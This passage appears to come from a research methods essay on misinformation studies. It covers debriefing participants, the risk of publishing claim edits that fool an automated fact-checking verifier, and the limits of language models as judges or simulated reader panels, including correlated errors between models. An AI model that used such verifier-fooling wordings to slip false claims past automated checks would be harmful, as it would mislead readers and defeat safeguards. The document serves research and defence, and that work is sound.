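People who had seen neither gave an average of 4.29. So after the delay, people who saw the claim uncorrected were more misinformed than if they had not taken part in the study, while those who saw a correction were no worse off. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* also found that belief partly returned, and that corrections lasted best when they labelled both the false detail and the true one. The debriefing should therefore say that the bridge opened in 1975, not 1990, instead of only calling the claim false.

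A few false beliefs persist after careful correction. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) contacted 1,547 people a week after correcting the invented COVID-19 stories they had read. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the corrected stories 18.9 for truth, compared with 22.1 for invented stories they had not seen. However, after a second correction, 21.6 per cent still believed a story linking the developers of a contact-tracing app to the data firm Cambridge Analytica. Greene and Murphy chose to debrief everyone because the study took place during the pandemic, so we can't tell how much belief would have faded without a debriefing.

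In the example study, each reader would see a page correcting only the 12 false claims they had read. Anyone who left early would get the same page through a clearly marked exit button or a message from the survey platform. A follow-up a week later would test whether the corrections still had an effect.

Publishing the edited claims would let other researchers check the results, but it would also give attackers a list of wordings that fool a verifier, ranked by how many people believe them. Westwood faced a similar choice and withheld the code for his survey agent. Rothschild and colleagues object that nobody can now verify his main results. One compromise is to publish the original claims, the paraphrases, the analysis code and the anonymous ratings, and share the successful edits only with researchers who agree not to pass them on. The verifier's developers should see these edits first,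 so they have time to fix the weakness.

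## Can language models stand in for human readers?

Some researchers now collect survey answers from language models because surveying people is slow and expensive. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, paid each participant $7.50 to rate 20 claims. In one test, they also collected about a million ratings from simulated readers. Collecting that many ratings from people at the same rate would have taken about 50,000 participants and cost about $375,000.

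Researchers commonly use language models in place of human readers in two ways. A model can act as a judge, which reads a text and estimates how credible an average reader would find it. Or it can receive a description of one person, called a persona, and answer as that person would. Repeating this with many personas produces a simulated panel, although one model usually gives all the answers. Several of the panels below use data from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

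### A single model as judge

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to select AI-written texts that readers would find convincing. The model was asked to score each text's credibility from 0 to 1 as an average online reader would see it, and to say whether people would share it. It accepted 8,201 of 10,794 texts, all of which scored at least 0.60 and were rated likely to spread.

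Two people then rated 180 of the texts for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing the judge's decisions. The accepted texts averaged 3.237 and the rejected ones 2.950, a difference of 0.287 points. The difference may be small partly because the judge rejected most texts for being unlikely to spread, not for being hard to believe. But the judge's credibility scores also had a correlation of only 0.222 with the human ratings. The two raters often disagreed, which limits how well any judge could match them, but correcting for this raises the correlation only to about 0.28.

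These figures don't measure belief in false claims. Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 accepted texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none clearly false. The raters also had to say how trustworthy a text would feel to an average reader, so they were predicting other people's reactions, just as the judge was.

The judge's decisions also depended on style. For the same topic and event, it accepted 90 per cent of third-person reports but only 45 per cent of texts that told the reader to do something. A study that relied on it would leave out many scam-like messages, whether or not they convince people. Kanaan and colleagues therefore use the judge to collect texts, not to measure how deceptive they are.

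### The misinformation playbook

Guo and colleagues catalogued persuasive strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They turned the results into a briefing, the "playbook", with a reminder that persuasive wording does not prove a claim false. They then tested the playbook on simulated readers and on people. Both groups rated, from 1 to 7, how believable they found claims drawn from the same set of 240 AI-written falsehoods and 40 true statements.

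| | 50 personas, played by GPT-4o-mini | People (155 without the briefing, 145 with it) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims, without and with briefing | 4.03 → 4.69 | 5.08 → 5.08 |
| False claims, without and with briefing | 3.25 → 2.63 | 3.03 → 2.80 |
| Discernment (true minus false), without and with briefing | 0.77 → 2.06 | 2.05 → 2.28 |
| Change in discernment | +1.29 | +0.23 (not significant) |

The personas overstated the briefing's benefit more than fivefold. Even the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for people, 0.58, is less than half the personas' gain.

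Part of the difference may come from prior exposure to the events. The claims concerned events after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ends, but the people took part in July 2026 and could remember the Paris Olympics or the collapse of the Baltimore bridge. The briefing raised the model's discernment to about the level people had reached without it. Even on topics that people called unfamiliar, their gain was 0.42 points, less than a third of the model's gain on claims for which its output indicated it had no facts.

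Another test involved no people. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 events, some using the playbook, and 100 personas rated them. Average believability was 2.68 for claims written without the playbook and 2.94 for those written with its most effective version. Briefing the personas lowered their ratings of all the claims by an average of 0.60 points, more than the playbook had raised them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from another company, then played 50 of the personas and rated 500 of the claims. Its ratings fell by 0.66 points after the briefing.

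Guo and colleagues say that these results are about machines, and that they did not think it appropriate to show participants so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods. We therefore don't know whether the playbook helps anyone write falsehoods that people believe, or whether the briefing would protect people from them. In the human experiment, the briefing did not lower belief in true claims, and it may help people judge unfamiliar ones.

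The second model adds less support than its similar result suggests. In the earlier test, a briefing without the reminder raised GPT-4o-mini's discernment by about a point and lowered Gemini's by 0.44 on the claims about which each model reported having no facts. People's discernment barely changed. Guo and colleagues did not repeat this briefing with Gemini on the 2,000 claims.

### What simulated panels get wrong

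Simulated panels predict average answers better than individual ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared personas built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset with the people they were modelled on, using 133 questions. The personas' average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.774. But on a typical question, the personas' answers had only 63 per cent of the spread of the human answers and explained just 4.4 per cent of the variation between people. More recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

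The averages can be wrong too. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the experiments that supplied those data, the average persona answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which it compares to the error from asking about ten people. Asking more people would reduce the sampling error, but adding personas would not reduce the panel's error. For a claim that 40 per cent of readers believe, 0.35 standard deviations is about 17 percentage points, much larger than the five-point effect that the example study was designed to detect. The errors would cancel out in a comparison of two wordings of a claim if the panel made the same error on both, but this would need to be tested.

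Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared models with people more directly. They gave models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys and asked the models to rate the same false claims those people had rated, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals." The models' answers correlated modestly with the real ones, and no model or prompt was consistently best. The models' answers were also far more predictable than people's.

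| Survey | Correlation between belief and sharing: people | Same: simulated | Variation in belief explained by profile: people | Same: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, US | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate, US | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

Simulated readers would nearly always share the claims they believed, while real people often believed claims they would not share or shared claims they did not believe. The models' answers also depended heavily on traits such as trust in science and political leaning. If an edit added a partisan phrase to a claim, a simulated panel might therefore greatly exaggerate how differently the two parties' supporters would react. All the claims were false, so the comparison does not show whether the models matched people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

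A study of edits depends most on how readers respond to a change, but models may respond as published research predicts rather than as people do. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues reminded participants about accuracy before asking which entertainment headlines they would share. The reminder did not detectably improve people's choices, but it clearly improved the personas' choices, as earlier research on political news would suggest. A persona might likewise rate concretely worded statements as truer because the well-known 2010 paper reported this effect, even though the finding has not replicated well.

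The choice of model can also determine the result. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested whether repeating a statement made four small models rate it as truer. Only Gemma 3 clearly showed this effect, as people do. GPT-5-nano's ratings did not change, and the other two models' responses did not match the human effect. Response bias can also vary within a single model. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites research in which Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to believe people's opinions about their friends but disbelieve people in videos of interrogations about cheating.

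### When the reader resembles the verifier

Using a language model in place of human readers can make the argument circular. If the model has the same weaknesses as the fact-checking model, edits that fool one will tend to fool the other, even if they wouldn't mislead people.

Suppose people believe 40 per cent of the rewrites that fooled the verifier and 40 per cent of those that didn't. A simulated reader that shares the verifier's weaknesses might accept 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. If the groups are the same size, its overall rate would match the human rate of 40 per cent, but researchers relying on it would wrongly conclude that people are three times as likely to believe a rewrite that fooled the verifier.

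*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model judged another's answers, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistakes itself. Using a judge from another company may not avoid this, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across companies, and even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

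Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another were equivalent to only about two independent judges. The same correction applies as for several judgements by one reader. If r is the average correlation between judges' errors, n judges are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to two if r is about 0.44, and at that correlation even 100 judges would be equivalent to little more than two. The correlation between 100 personas may be different, but it could well be high when one model plays them all. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for their 50 personas, but as they explain, it reflects how consistently one model responded under different personas, so it is not strong evidence about people.

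Language models can agree well with people overall and still share errors. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), two models each played the same four personas and decided whether groups of texts formed disinformation narratives. Their agreement with people (kappa 0.53 to 0.64) was about as high as people's agreement with each other (0.50 to 0.58). But the models shared a pattern of answers that differed from people's, and they tended to see disinformation more often. In one set, they recognised at most 26 per cent of the groups that people had marked as off-topic.

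A simulated reader can also make a false claim look less dangerous than it is. Peng and colleagues found that personas tended to answer factual questions with perfect knowledge, unlike the people they were imitating. A model that can correctly give an obscure film's release date may reject a wrong date that most readers would accept. So researchers can't assume that the share of a simulated panel that believes a claim is either a lower or an upper bound on the share of people who would.

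### Screening before a human study

A language model that judges texts imperfectly can still be useful if the final measurement comes from human readers. It could flag unreadable rewrites, find claims that hardly anyone would believe, or help researchers choose which texts to show people. It could also reduce how many harmful falsehoods participants have to read.

How much this helps depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with human belief. Suppose researchers want to study the most believable 200 of 1,000 rewrites. On average, 40 per cent of readers believe a rewrite, with a standard deviation of 15 points between rewrites. If the correlation is 0.222, as in *Beyond Belief*, readers will believe the judge's top 200 about 45 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.774, they would believe them about 56 per cent of the time. But the higher correlation comes from questions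 on very different subjects, and rewrites of similar claims are probably harder to rank.

Researchers have to calibrate a judge before relying on it, by comparing its scores with human answers on the same kind of text. Some existing calibrations are small. *VEX-Bench* (2026) calibrated GPT-5.2 on 100 misinformation articles that people had scored for qualities such as how well they imitated journalism and how hard they were to check. It also gave the judge five example articles in its instructions, chosen from those that were difficult to align with the human scores. This can work for rating articles, but the judge may still be poor at predicting what readers believe. The final test should also exclude any articles used to adjust the judge.

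*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to using models to rate words, recommends collecting human ratings for at least several hundred words. It also recommends testing the model on new ratings, because the model may have learnt published ones during training. It advises against publishing a model's ratings if nobody has validated the method on human data.

To calibrate a language model on edited claims, people would have to judge both the original and the edited wording, because a model may correctly rank a plausible rumour above "Tipper Gore was created in 1048" but be unable to predict whether an edit adds or removes five points of belief. Testing 300 claims in two wordings, with 92 readers for each wording, would take 55,200 judgements. If each person made 24 judgements, this would require 2,300 readers, about four times as many as the example study needs. Using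 fewer readers per claim would make the calibration rougher, and it may still be worthwhile only if researchers use the model in many studies.

They would also have to recalibrate it for a new verifier or kind of edit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends a separate calibration for each pairing of model and judge. Here, that means checking whether the judge overestimates belief more for edits that fooled the verifier than for edits that did not. In the earlier example, the judge's average was correct, and only this check would have revealed the error.

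Finally, the human study should include a random sample of the texts that the judge rejected. Otherwise, if the judge wrongly rejects a style that people find convincing, the researchers will miss the mistake.
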